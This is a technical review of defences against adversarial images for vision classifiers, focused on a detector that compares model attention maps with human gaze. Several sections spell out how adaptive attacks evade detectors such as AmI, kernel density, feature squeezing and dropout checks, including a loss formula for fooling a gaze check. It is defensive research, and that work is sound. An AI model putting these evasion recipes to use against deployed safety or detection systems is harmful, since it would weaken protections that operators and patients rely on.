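### The defeat of Attacks Meet Interpretability

Attacks Meet Interpretability, the face recognition detector that relies on neurons for nameable features such as eyes and noses, failed against an attacker who ignored it. The abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, is the single word "No." The original paper had specified no threat model, and Carlini learned from its authors that the intended limit on pixel changes was 0.01 of the pixel range, about a third of what almost all earlier work allowed.

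Carlini made pictures that fooled the original network with high confidence, and kept trying until the detector's second network happened to make the same mistake. This took a median of 25 attempts. The detector caught none of the final pictures, although it wrongly rejected 9.9 percent of ordinary photographs.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini had counted only pictures on which both networks made the same mistake. They also found that the detector depends heavily on β, which controls how strongly the second network amplifies the chosen neurons. They reproduced Carlini's result with his code at the default β of 60, but when β was 5, the detector caught the pictures that had got past it.

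In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran 6,705 pictures from a Carlini-style attack through the detector at β = 5. It flagged all 1,320 that the classifier got wrong, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that the classifier still got right. Because it flagged 93 percent of all the pictures, it would have caught most of the successful attacks whatever it measured.

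Ma and Ye could reproduce the original paper's detection rates only by choosing β separately for each attack, but a defender has to choose β before knowing which attack will come. For one attack that adds a patch, the detector caught 97 percent at β = 8 and 19 percent at the default. The pictures in the re-test were also not made to fool the detector at β = 5, so the result does not show that this new setting would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

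A gaze check has many settings, including the width of the blur, the layer the attention map comes from, and the detection threshold. Its developers should choose all of them before the test and use the same values against every attack.

### Why attention in the right place does not fix the label

The joint attacks succeed because a heatmap shows where the evidence for a label lies, and the label depends on what the network finds there. Suppose that a simple classifier has two features, one for curved necks and one for white plumage. Both respond only on the bird, with the same spatial pattern. The classifier calculates

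flamingo = 1.0 × neck + 0.2 × plumage

egret = 0.2 × neck + 1.0 × plumage

and predicts the class with the higher score. A perturbation weakens the neck feature a little and strengthens the plumage feature:

| Picture | Neck | Plumage | Flamingo score | Egret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Attacked | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The attack changes the picture's label from "flamingo" to "egret". A CAM heatmap sums the features at each location with the same weights as the class score, so the clean and attacked maps both lie entirely on the bird and differ only in overall strength. Once each map is scaled to sum to 1, the two are identical. Every measure of mismatch with human gaze therefore gives the same value for both pictures, however accurate the gaze recording is.

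A real network has far more features, which gives the attacker more combinations to choose from. Some of these features respond to the background. An attack designed without considering the detector may well use them, but an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid them.

The attack can work even when the false class looks little like the true one, as when a bird is labeled a nematode. Zhang and colleagues chose their false labels at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and still kept the maps in place.

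Some attacks depend on evidence away from the main object, such as a visible patch or an added object in the background. Comparing where the model attends with where people look may still catch those attacks, but it cannot catch an attacker who can change how the network responds to the object itself.

### Does the joint goal require a larger perturbation?

Defenders can reply that fooling both the classifier and the detector is harder than fooling the classifier alone. Any perturbation that fools both also changes the label, so for a given picture, the smallest perturbation that fools both is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the label. If it is much larger, the detector forces the attacker to make changes that people might notice.

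Zhang and colleagues prove a result for integrated gradients that supports this reply. Let F be the network's output for the false class, and let Δmᵢ be pixel i's contribution to the change in that output, with the clean picture as the baseline. The contributions add up to the whole change, so

F(x′) − F(x) = Σᵢ Δmᵢ ≤ Σᵢ |Δmᵢ|

An attack that raises the probability of the false class by 0.9 must therefore change this map by at least 0.9 in total. The team notes that the limit may still leave room for an effective attack. A gaze check has a further weakness because the formula doesn't restrict where the map changes. All of the change could fall on the bird, where people are looking anyway.

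*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a classifier that takes several glances at a picture, using a form of attention modelled on human vision, and that was trained on adversarial examples. Some of the attacks that fooled it contained large structures from the false class that a person could recognise. These drew the model's attention away from the main object, which is the kind of shift a gaze check is meant to detect. But the attacks were not designed to keep the attention in place, and the robustness came from changing the classifier, whereas a detector leaves the classifier unchanged.

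In the experiments on ordinary classifiers, the joint attack succeeded about as often as the ordinary attack, so any extra perturbation it needed was too small to matter at the budgets tested. The difference might be larger at much smaller budgets, so a test of a gaze check should plot the attacker's success rate against ε twice, once for the classifier alone and once with the detector running. The gap between the curves shows how much protection the detector adds. If the detector raises the ε an attacker needs from 1/255 to 3/255, it adds some protection, but a person would probably not notice either perturbation.

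### Maps that resist manipulation

Another reply is that better mapping methods would take away the attacker's control. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the geometry of the network. Consider all the pictures for which the network gives the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient map at each picture points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way. For normalised gradient maps h of two nearby pictures p and q on this surface,

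‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q)

where λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and d is the distance along the surface.

The sharp bends come from the ReLU, a function in the network that sets negative numbers to zero and so has a kink at zero. The team replaced it with a rounded version when computing the map and left the classifier unchanged. This restored the original maps, and the smoothed maps remained substantially more robust when the attacker targeted them directly. McCoppin and colleagues cite further work from 2022 by Dombrowski's group on making explanations robust, but consider the problem unsolved for analysts who face unfamiliar classes or use traditional mapping methods.

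Smoothing should help against false alarms on demand, where the attacker moves the map without changing the label. But it may make a hidden attack easier, where the attacker changes the label and wants the map to stay on the bird. The gaze check works only if the map moves when an attack changes the label, and a map that hardly reacts to small perturbations may hardly react to that one either.

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach, training the RTS network to produce maps that differ as much as possible between clean pictures and their joint attacks. Afterwards the joint attack could no longer keep the maps similar, and the maps of clean pictures hardly changed. This is closer to what a gaze check needs, although a different map is not necessarily further from human gaze. The retrained network also reacted strongly when random noise made the classifier err, so it would probably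 flag ordinary mistakes too.

The same team suggests combining several mapping methods, because an attack on one often disturbs the others. It warns that an attacker could include all the methods in the joint goal, and leaves both the defence and this attack to later work.

None of these methods protects against a model trained to produce misleading maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that such training can manipulate explanations arbitrarily. That threat comes from whoever supplies the classifier, while the gaze check is meant to detect tampered images, so a defence against one may not work against the other.

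### Gaze that the attacker cannot reach

The most distinctive argument for the detector's robustness is that an attacker can't compute gradients through a live operator's eyes, although they could through a gaze prediction model. Small perturbations are also unlikely to redirect human gaze.

But the gaze deviation score compares the model's attention map with the human gaze map H, and the attacker controls the attention map. Where the upper bound above applies, the attacker does not need to know H, because keeping the attention map close to the clean one keeps the score close to its clean value wherever the operator looks. An attacker who wants a still lower score can usually guess where the operator will look, for example at the bird when the task is to name a bird.

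Live gaze is still useful when the attacker has to change the model's attention map. With a visible patch, for example, the classifier's output may have to depend on the patch, and the attacker cannot be sure how many fixations the patch will attract. Live gaze also helps when the clean picture already has a high score, because the attacker then has to move the map towards a target they only partly know.

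Researchers could measure how much this secrecy helps without recording anyone new. The 100 photographs from Aalborg already have human gaze maps, and gaze should hardly change when ε is small. They could test the same joint attack with three kinds of attacker: one who only keeps the model's attention map close to its map for the clean image, one who uses a gaze prediction model, and one who has the real recordings. If all three succeed about equally often, hiding the gaze recordings gives no protection.

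### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr proves that a robust detector for perturbations of size ε can be turned into a slow but robust classifier for perturbations of size ε/2. The proof resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. A similar argument turns a robust classifier for ε/2 into a slow detector for ε, so the two problems are equally hard apart from speed and the factor of two.

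A tester can use the proof to check a claim before anyone attacks the detector. Tramèr adds the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The implied slow classifier is right on at least the remaining share of pictures, even under attack. Suppose somebody reported 5 percent false positives and 10 percent misses at ε = 10 steps for a gaze check on ResNet-50, which mislabels about 23 percent of ImageNet photographs. The implied classifier would be right on at least 100 − 5 − 10 − 23 = 62 percent of pictures at ε = 5 steps. The robust classifier Tramèr used for comparison reached 30 percent. Newer classifiers may do better, so a tester should use the best current figure.

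A modest claim passes this check easily. If a detector has a 1 percent false positive rate and misses 60 percent of attacks, roughly the best that the Aalborg data suggested for static attacks, the guaranteed share is only 16 percent.

Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would be surprising even though it is slow, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by using more computing time. He says the evidence points instead to a shortage of training data, and his construction uses no more data than the detector did. If a detector seems very robust, therefore, either its developers have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, or their results are wrong.

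The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches. It requires a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, and the number of neighbouring pixels that a patch covers does not. The proof is therefore no reason to doubt strong results for a gaze check against patches.

Nobody appears to have published on whether the proof covers live gaze, so what follows is reasoning. Tramèr defines a detector as a function of the picture alone, so the proof applies directly to predicted gaze. Live gaze adds information from outside the computer, which weakens the objection that robustness cannot come from computing time alone. Tramèr also accepts human perception as evidence that robust classification is possible, so a system that consults a person could be robust without any breakthrough in machine learning.

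The construction still works if a person looks only once. Suppose an attacked picture z lies within ε/2 of the clean picture x, and that a person's gaze is the same for any two pictures this close. A person looks at z once, and the computer records the gaze. The computer then searches the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the gaze check accepts, using the same recording each time, and returns the classifier's label for that picture. The search succeeds if the check accepts x, and the label is correct if the check is robust at ε.

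A robust gaze check would thus yield a classifier that resists attacks at ε/2 and whose only extra information is a record of where somebody looked. For an image of a flamingo, that record gives the bird's position but not its species. The classifier would still have to tell a flamingo from an egret, even though the attacker can alter the bird's pixels. Knowing the position might help, because the classifier could ignore the background, but it seems unlikely to make the task easy. Near-perfect results against adaptive attacks would therefore deserve suspicion, even with live gaze.

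## How the gaze check compares with conventional detectors

Most detectors use neither gaze nor attention maps. Some compare the classifier's internal features with those of ordinary pictures, some alter or rebuild the picture and see what changes, and others train a second network on known attacks. These detectors have published detection rates, which the gaze check lacks, but many of those rates were measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

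### What conventional detectors measure

The last hidden layer of a classifier reduces a picture to a list of numbers, its features, from which the network computes the label. Genuine pictures of a class tend to have similar features, so a flamingo that an attack has turned into a "nematode" may lie some distance from real nematodes. Kernel density estimation, one of the methods tested by Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, compares the picture with the training pictures of the predicted class:

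KDE(x) = (1/n) Σₛ exp(−‖z(x) − z(s)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the picture's features, s runs over the n training pictures, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which must be a mistake.) Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training nematodes. A real nematode at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them scores about 0.25. An attacked flamingo at distances 3, 3 and 4 scores about 0.00008, and the detector flags it.

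The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how features normally vary:

m(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class. A feature that normally varies a lot adds little to it. If two unrelated features each lie 2 units from the class average, and their variances are 4 and 0.25, the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance and the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

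Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. As Bhusal and colleagues describe it, the method applies image filters, compares the class probabilities before and after filtering, and sets its threshold using clean images. One possible filter replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square. If the perturbation's signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, averaging nine of them cuts its strength to about a third, while the flamingo's neck stays visible. Suppose the probabilities for "nematode", "flamingo" and everything else change from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The absolute differences add up to 0.85 + 0.77 + 0.08 = 1.70, out of a maximum of 2.

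MagNet uses denoisers, networks trained on clean pictures to reconstruct their input. These should reconstruct clean pictures more accurately than attacked ones, so MagNet flags pictures with a large reconstruction error. Bhusal and colleagues report that MagNet and feature squeezing work on small pictures such as handwritten digits but not on larger ones such as ImageNet photographs.

A rough calculation suggests why reconstruction error is a poor signal for photographs. Suppose a denoiser misses the pixels of a detailed photograph by 10 steps out of 255 on average, and completely removes a perturbation of 2 steps. If the two errors are unrelated, the total is √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2 steps. The ordinary difference between an easy and a difficult photograph would hide an increase of 0.2 steps.

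The remaining approach is to train a second network to separate clean pictures from attacked ones, using either the picture itself or the classifier's internal features. Training requires examples of attacks, and the detector may fail on attacks unlike those examples.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers using their own C&W attack. Even without adapting the attack to the detectors, they found six significantly less effective than their developers had believed. They then designed an adaptive attack for each detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

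One of the trained detectors read the internal layers of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It caught 99 percent of simple attacks, but only 81 percent of C&W images, with a false positive rate of 28 percent. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class:

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F holds the classifier's scores for its N classes, and Z_D is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the highest class score is 12 and Z_D is 0.3, the extra class scores 15.6 and becomes the combined network's output. If Z_D is −0.3, the extra class scores only 8.4, so the output is still the classifier's top class. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on this combined network, with any class except the extra one as the target. The perturbations grew by 34 percent on average and remained invisible.

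One attack on kernel density estimation added a penalty that falls to zero only when the picture scores as more typical of the false class than half of the training pictures do. This fooled the detector on MNIST, but the average perturbation, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and attacked pictures, rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which people might begin to notice. An attack without the penalty was enough on CIFAR-10, where the attacked picture scored as more typical than the original in 80 percent of cases.

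The same recipe fits a gaze check. If S is the gaze deviation score and t the threshold, an attacker would minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(S(x′) − t, 0))

where ℓ is the penalty for missing the false label and c sets its weight. The last term disappears once the score is below the threshold.

The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the network about 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and flagged a picture if the output varied too much. It caught 95 percent of ordinary C&W images on CIFAR-10. The first attack designed to evade it still had 60 percent of its images detected, because the attack's formula gave the search poor directions. A second version looked for a perturbation that worked on many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations about five times as large, but people still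 could not see them.

Another detector depended on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. It used principal component analysis, which re-expresses pictures as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary, and attacked digits contained more of the last patterns. But those patterns consisted mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which the attack had brightened slightly. On CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference. A gaze check could similarly appear to detect attacks if its clean and attacked pictures differed in some way unrelated to the attack, such as their sharpness or the people who viewed them.

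### After 2017

Later tests, such as those of Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, had similar results. Bhusal and colleagues mention a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the scores of competing classes change. It needed more than 2,000 noisy copies of each image, and another team got past it with adversarial images made to respond to the noise as clean ones do.

Testing has improved, but unevenly. In 2024 and 2025, PASA, ViTGuard and PROTEGO were all tested by their own developers against adaptive attacks, but a developer's own attack may be too weak, as the dropout example shows.

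Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, propose a detector that slides a dark square across the picture and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes:

H(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the square is at position i, and n is the number of positions. With two classes, probabilities of 99 and 1 percent add 0.08 bits at one position, while probabilities of 60 and 40 percent add 0.97 bits. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's output was much less steady on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The detector's accuracy was above 62 percent in most cases and reached 96.5 percent.

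Accuracy is hard to interpret here. As Carlini and Wagner point out, 60 percent accuracy can be very useful if the detector raises no false alarms, or worthless if it flags many natural pictures. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The C&W attack also lets an attacker demand a larger margin for the false label, which might keep the classifier confident behind the square. Instability is also not a reliable sign of an attack in general. In PASA's results on CIFAR-10, random noise disturbed clean pictures more than attacked ones.

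In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) study networks that label every pixel of a robot's view. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass many detectors, but report neither an adaptive test nor a false positive rate. Much of their evidence concerns the damage an attack does rather than how well their detector finds it. In the first ten rounds of training, the accuracy on validation pictures is always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, as one would expect from a set of three pictures, but they don't give the size of the set.

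Detection rates for classifiers do not apply to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. An attacker may want to change one sentence of the answer, so there may be no predicted class whose training pictures a density detector could use. A detector that reads the features of the model's vision component would avoid this problem. PROTEGO reads such features, but its developers tested it only on ordinary classifiers. A gaze check would need gaze data from people who were asked the same question as the model.

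### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different datasets, networks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The cost and delay entries are estimates based on the steps involved. "Not measured" means not measured in the tests that produced the other figures in the same column.

| | Feature statistics | Feature squeezing | Reconstruction | Trained detector | Gaze check |
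|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Features of clean training pictures | Clean pictures for the threshold | Clean pictures to train the denoiser | Clean and attacked pictures | Clean pictures with live or predicted gaze |
| Cost per input | Comparison with stored features | One classification per altered copy | One reconstruction, sometimes a second classification | One pass through a small network | A heatmap, plus a gaze prediction or a person's time |
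| Delay | Very short | Short | Short | Very short | Seconds with live gaze, short with predicted gaze |
| Inputs covered | Any input with usable features | Inputs that survive simplification | Inputs like the denoiser's training data | Attacks like those in training | Pictures in which the evidence has a location |
| False positives on unusual clean inputs | 70% of house numbers (Mahalanobis, Borji) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
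| Static attacks | 98% detected at 5% false positives (Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10) | 98.6% detected (smoothing, ImageNet) | AUROC 0.75 to 1.00 (ViTGuard, Tiny-ImageNet) | 81% detected at 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Not measured |
| Adaptive attacks | Evaded with perturbations 1.9 times as large (kernel density, MNIST) | 16.5% detected (smoothing, ImageNet) | Withstood its developers' own attack (ViTGuard) | Evaded with perturbations 34% larger (CIFAR-10) | Not measured |

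The two figures for feature squeezing come from the joint attacks of Zhang and colleagues on a classifier and its heatmap.

The gaze check applies to the narrowest range of tasks. Feature statistics also work for sound or text, but the gaze check needs an image and a class that can be located in it. Labels such as "overexposed" or "foggy" have no such location, so a person's fixations would be little help in checking them.

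### When a gaze score could add information

A second detector is useful only if it can separate attacked pictures from clean ones among pictures that got the same result from the first. In Borji's test, the Mahalanobis detector had a detection rate of 98 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. At those rates, if 100 out of 100,000 pictures were attacked, it would flag 98 attacks and 4,995 clean pictures. If a gaze check flagged 40 percent of attacks and 10 percent of clean pictures, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, requiring both to flag a picture would leave about 39 attacks and 500 clean pictures. The share of flagged pictures that are attacks would rise from 1.9 to 7.3 percent, but more than half of the attacks that the first detector caught would get through.

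The two detectors' errors may well be related, since an unfamiliar object can have odd features and also draw the classifier's attention to the wrong place. In the worst case, the gaze check would flag all 4,995 clean pictures that the first detector flagged. Attacks would then make up about 39 of some 5,000 flagged pictures, or 0.8 percent, which is worse than using the first detector alone. A developer should therefore measure how often both detectors flag the same clean picture before combining them.

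The gaze check seems most likely to help when the features look normal but the classifier relies on a part of the image where people wouldn't look, as when an attacker adds a ping-pong ball to the background of a dog picture. The classifier's features may closely resemble those of real ping-pong balls, in which case a density detector would not flag the picture. A density detector is more likely to help when a small perturbation changes how the network responds to the dog itself, because the attack might then show up only in the features.

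These differences help against attackers who ignore the detectors. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defences. Two had components designed to work well together, and the third joined three independent defences. The attacker defeated all three combinations, and every component, with small perturbations.

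One explanation is geometric. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that an attacker can change, while each detector reduces the picture to a single score. For very small changes, keeping one score constant rules out one direction of change, so keeping five constant still leaves 150,523 directions. The attacker fails only if every direction that helps change the label also raises one of the scores, or if the scores change too abruptly for this approximation to hold. A gaze deviation score would add one more such constraint. Reducing the human and model maps to one number discards most of their detail, so a detector that compared several regions separately would constrain the attacker somewhat more.

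*ATHENA* (2020) argues for larger and more varied combinations. It trains many classifiers, each on pictures altered in a different way, and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. No group of two or three alterations worked against every attack, but the classifiers, each a weak defence alone, complemented each other as their number and variety grew. He and colleagues tested much smaller combinations, so the two results are compatible. The larger combination needs more computation, because the system classifies every picture many times. Detectors would be harder to combine in such numbers, because their false alarms accumulate if any one of them can reject a picture.

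### Using gaze to harden the classifier

Developers can also use gaze, or an imitation of eye movements, to make the classifier itself resist attacks, which produces no alarms for a person to review. The idea is older than most of the detectors above. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that showing a network only part of the picture, as if the eye had fixated there, weakened the perturbation's effect on the class scores. Its explanation is that networks still recognize an object well when its size or position changes, but such changes make the perturbation less effective.

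Any such method has to compete with adversarial training, which solves a problem in two layers:

min_θ E [ max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x′, y) ]

For each training picture, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss J. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. With ten attack steps per picture, this takes roughly eleven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

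Zoran and colleagues used adversarial training on a ResNet-152 and on their own classifier, which takes 16 successive glances at the network's internal features. After 1,000 rounds of an attack aimed at random false labels, at ε = 16 steps, the ResNet classified 29.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly and the glancing classifier 38.7 percent. A longer search during training raised these figures to 36.2 and 46.1 percent, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 71 to 64 percent for the ResNet and from about 73 to 65 percent for the glancing classifier. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, the glancing classifier was right on only 9.8 percent of pictures. Training its versions took between 42 and 70 hours on 128 specialised processor cores.

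#### A model that takes several glances

In *Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) imitate the eye more closely. One part of their model processes the whole picture at low resolution and selects where to look. A second part processes the area around that point as a retina would, sharply in the centre and coarsely towards the edge, and accumulates information over several glances. The first part learns by trial and error, with a reward whenever a glance improves the classification. A further rule makes it less likely to return to places it has already visited.

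The model's attention came to resemble people's, even though it wasn't trained on human gaze. On Salicon, the collection of mouse movements, its maps had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ones, compared with 0.20 for a plain convolutional network mapped with the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

The team attacked models trained on 100 ImageNet classes with 100 steps of PGD. They averaged each step over 40 slightly different sets of fixations so that randomness in the model's fixations would not hide a weakness. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after 12 glances, with ε ranging from about 0.5/255 to 2.6/255.

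| Attack | ε | Plain network | Retina model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.002 | 91.5% | 28.2% |
| Any wrong label | 0.007 | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| Chosen wrong label | 0.005 | 98.8% | 13.6% |
| Chosen wrong label | 0.01 | 99.8% | 55.2% |

The gain is large at very small perturbations and shrinks quickly as they grow. The retina model is less accurate on clean pictures, at 76.6 percent against 80.8 percent. A plain network with adversarial training best resisted attacks aimed at a chosen label. Without adversarial training, Zoran and colleagues' glancing model did little better than the plain network.

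Random or preset fixations gave about the same robustness as learned ones, with no significant difference, which is the most relevant result for a gaze check. Robustness fell when the model could keep returning to the same place, so varying the view seems to matter more than looking where a person would. Choi and colleagues caution that ImageNet pictures mostly show one large object, which random fixations will often hit too.

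#### Rebuilding the picture from glimpses

*SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. The system divides the picture into 16 squares. In each glimpse, it keeps one square at full resolution and a random 6 percent of the pixels elsewhere. After three glimpses, a network trained on clean pictures fills in what is missing, and the classifier labels the result. A separate network learns which square to sample next. The system uses no recordings of human gaze.

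Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was as follows under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| ResNet-50 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fast adversarial training | 49.6 | 42.4 | 30.8 |
| SAFER-AiD, five preset fixations | 51.3 | 47.7 | 36.5 |
| SAFER-AiD, learned fixations | 55.4 | 51.9 | 40.4 |

The last row needs caution because the attack could not compute gradients through the network that chooses the fixations, so it did not target the whole system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not fairly assess the learned fixations. The row with preset fixations avoids that problem, but a strong attack on it should also average over many random choices of pixels, as Choi and colleagues averaged over fixations. The comparison method was a fast form of adversarial training, so the table does not show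 that SAFER-AiD beats the strongest form.

SAFER-AiD took about 13 hours to train on one graphics card and can then protect different classifiers. Fast adversarial training took about 12 hours on four cards and must be repeated for each new classifier.

A second set of tests used attacks prepared on other networks, at ε = 16/255. In one of them, average accuracy was 28.7 percent without a defence, 46.5 percent with random fixations and 50.3 percent with learned ones. Across all eight such comparisons, random fixations produced between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement seen with learned ones. Learning where to fixate helped, but most of the protection came from discarding pixels and rebuilding the picture.

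#### Where human gaze comes in

Choi's and Liu's methods imitate eye movements without using gaze data. Velychko's thesis uses real fixations from the people who learned to classify artificial objects called Greebles. It compares training a network on full images, on scaled patches and on padded patches, which imitate the narrow angle that people see sharply. It also compares six ways of testing, including on patches placed according to human gaze and on images overlaid with a gaze heatmap.

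Training on padded patches worked better than training on full images, and accuracy on patches stayed stable as the perturbations grew stronger. All the models did best on heatmap overlays and on padded patches placed by gaze. These results are encouraging, but a patch also removes the perturbation from the rest of the image. Crediting gaze for the robustness would require comparing these patches with same-sized patches elsewhere on the object. The method also needs human gaze data for every test image, so it has the same practical limits as the gaze check.

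*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, which relies on predicted gaze, estimates how accurate its model could be with a better choice of fixation point. It counts a picture as correct if any of 49 fixation points gives the right label. On every dataset, the model was more accurate on clean pictures by this measure than an adversarially trained model. But picking the best point requires knowing the right label, and 49 attempts would raise almost any classifier's measured accuracy. The result is an upper limit on the accuracy possible from choosing one of these points.

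If a model's label for a picture depends on where it looks first, that might itself reveal an attack. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) shows an attacked picture of a goldfish that a glancing model labelled correctly only when it started near the head. A detector could classify a picture from several starting points, including one that a person looked at, and flag the picture if the labels disagreed. An attacker who knew about this detector could search for a perturbation that works from every starting point, as the attack on dropout worked across random versions of a network, but the perturbation would probably have to be larger.

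### Choosing for a particular setting

An analyst who has time to name every object doesn't need an eye tracker, because comparing the analyst's labels with the classifier's is enough. If there are too many pictures for that, a feature-based detector can prioritize them for the analyst. An eye tracker would be worth testing where the analyst scans pictures without labelling each one, because it could flag pictures in which the classifier relied on something the analyst ignored.

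In a clinic, the radiologist's report can already be compared with the classifier's findings. A conventional detector is easier to install than an eye tracker, but a clinic should set the detector's threshold on its own X-rays and check separately how often it flags rare diseases. A detector that flags unusual features could reject X-rays of the patients who most need a second opinion. Using a flag to prompt a closer reading would be safer than using it to withhold the classifier's result. Controlling who can alter files between the scanner and the classifier may prevent more attacks than any detector would catch.

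An unattended system has no live gaze data, so the reasonable starting point is a classifier with adversarial training, tested at the perturbation sizes the operator expects. The operator would have to accept some loss of accuracy on clean pictures. If retraining is impossible, a preprocessing step such as SAFER-AiD is an alternative, once someone has tested the complete system by attacking it. A detector can then hold back suspicious pictures where a delay does little harm, as in an upload filter. A car cannot wait for a reviewer, so it would need a safe response to a flag, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.
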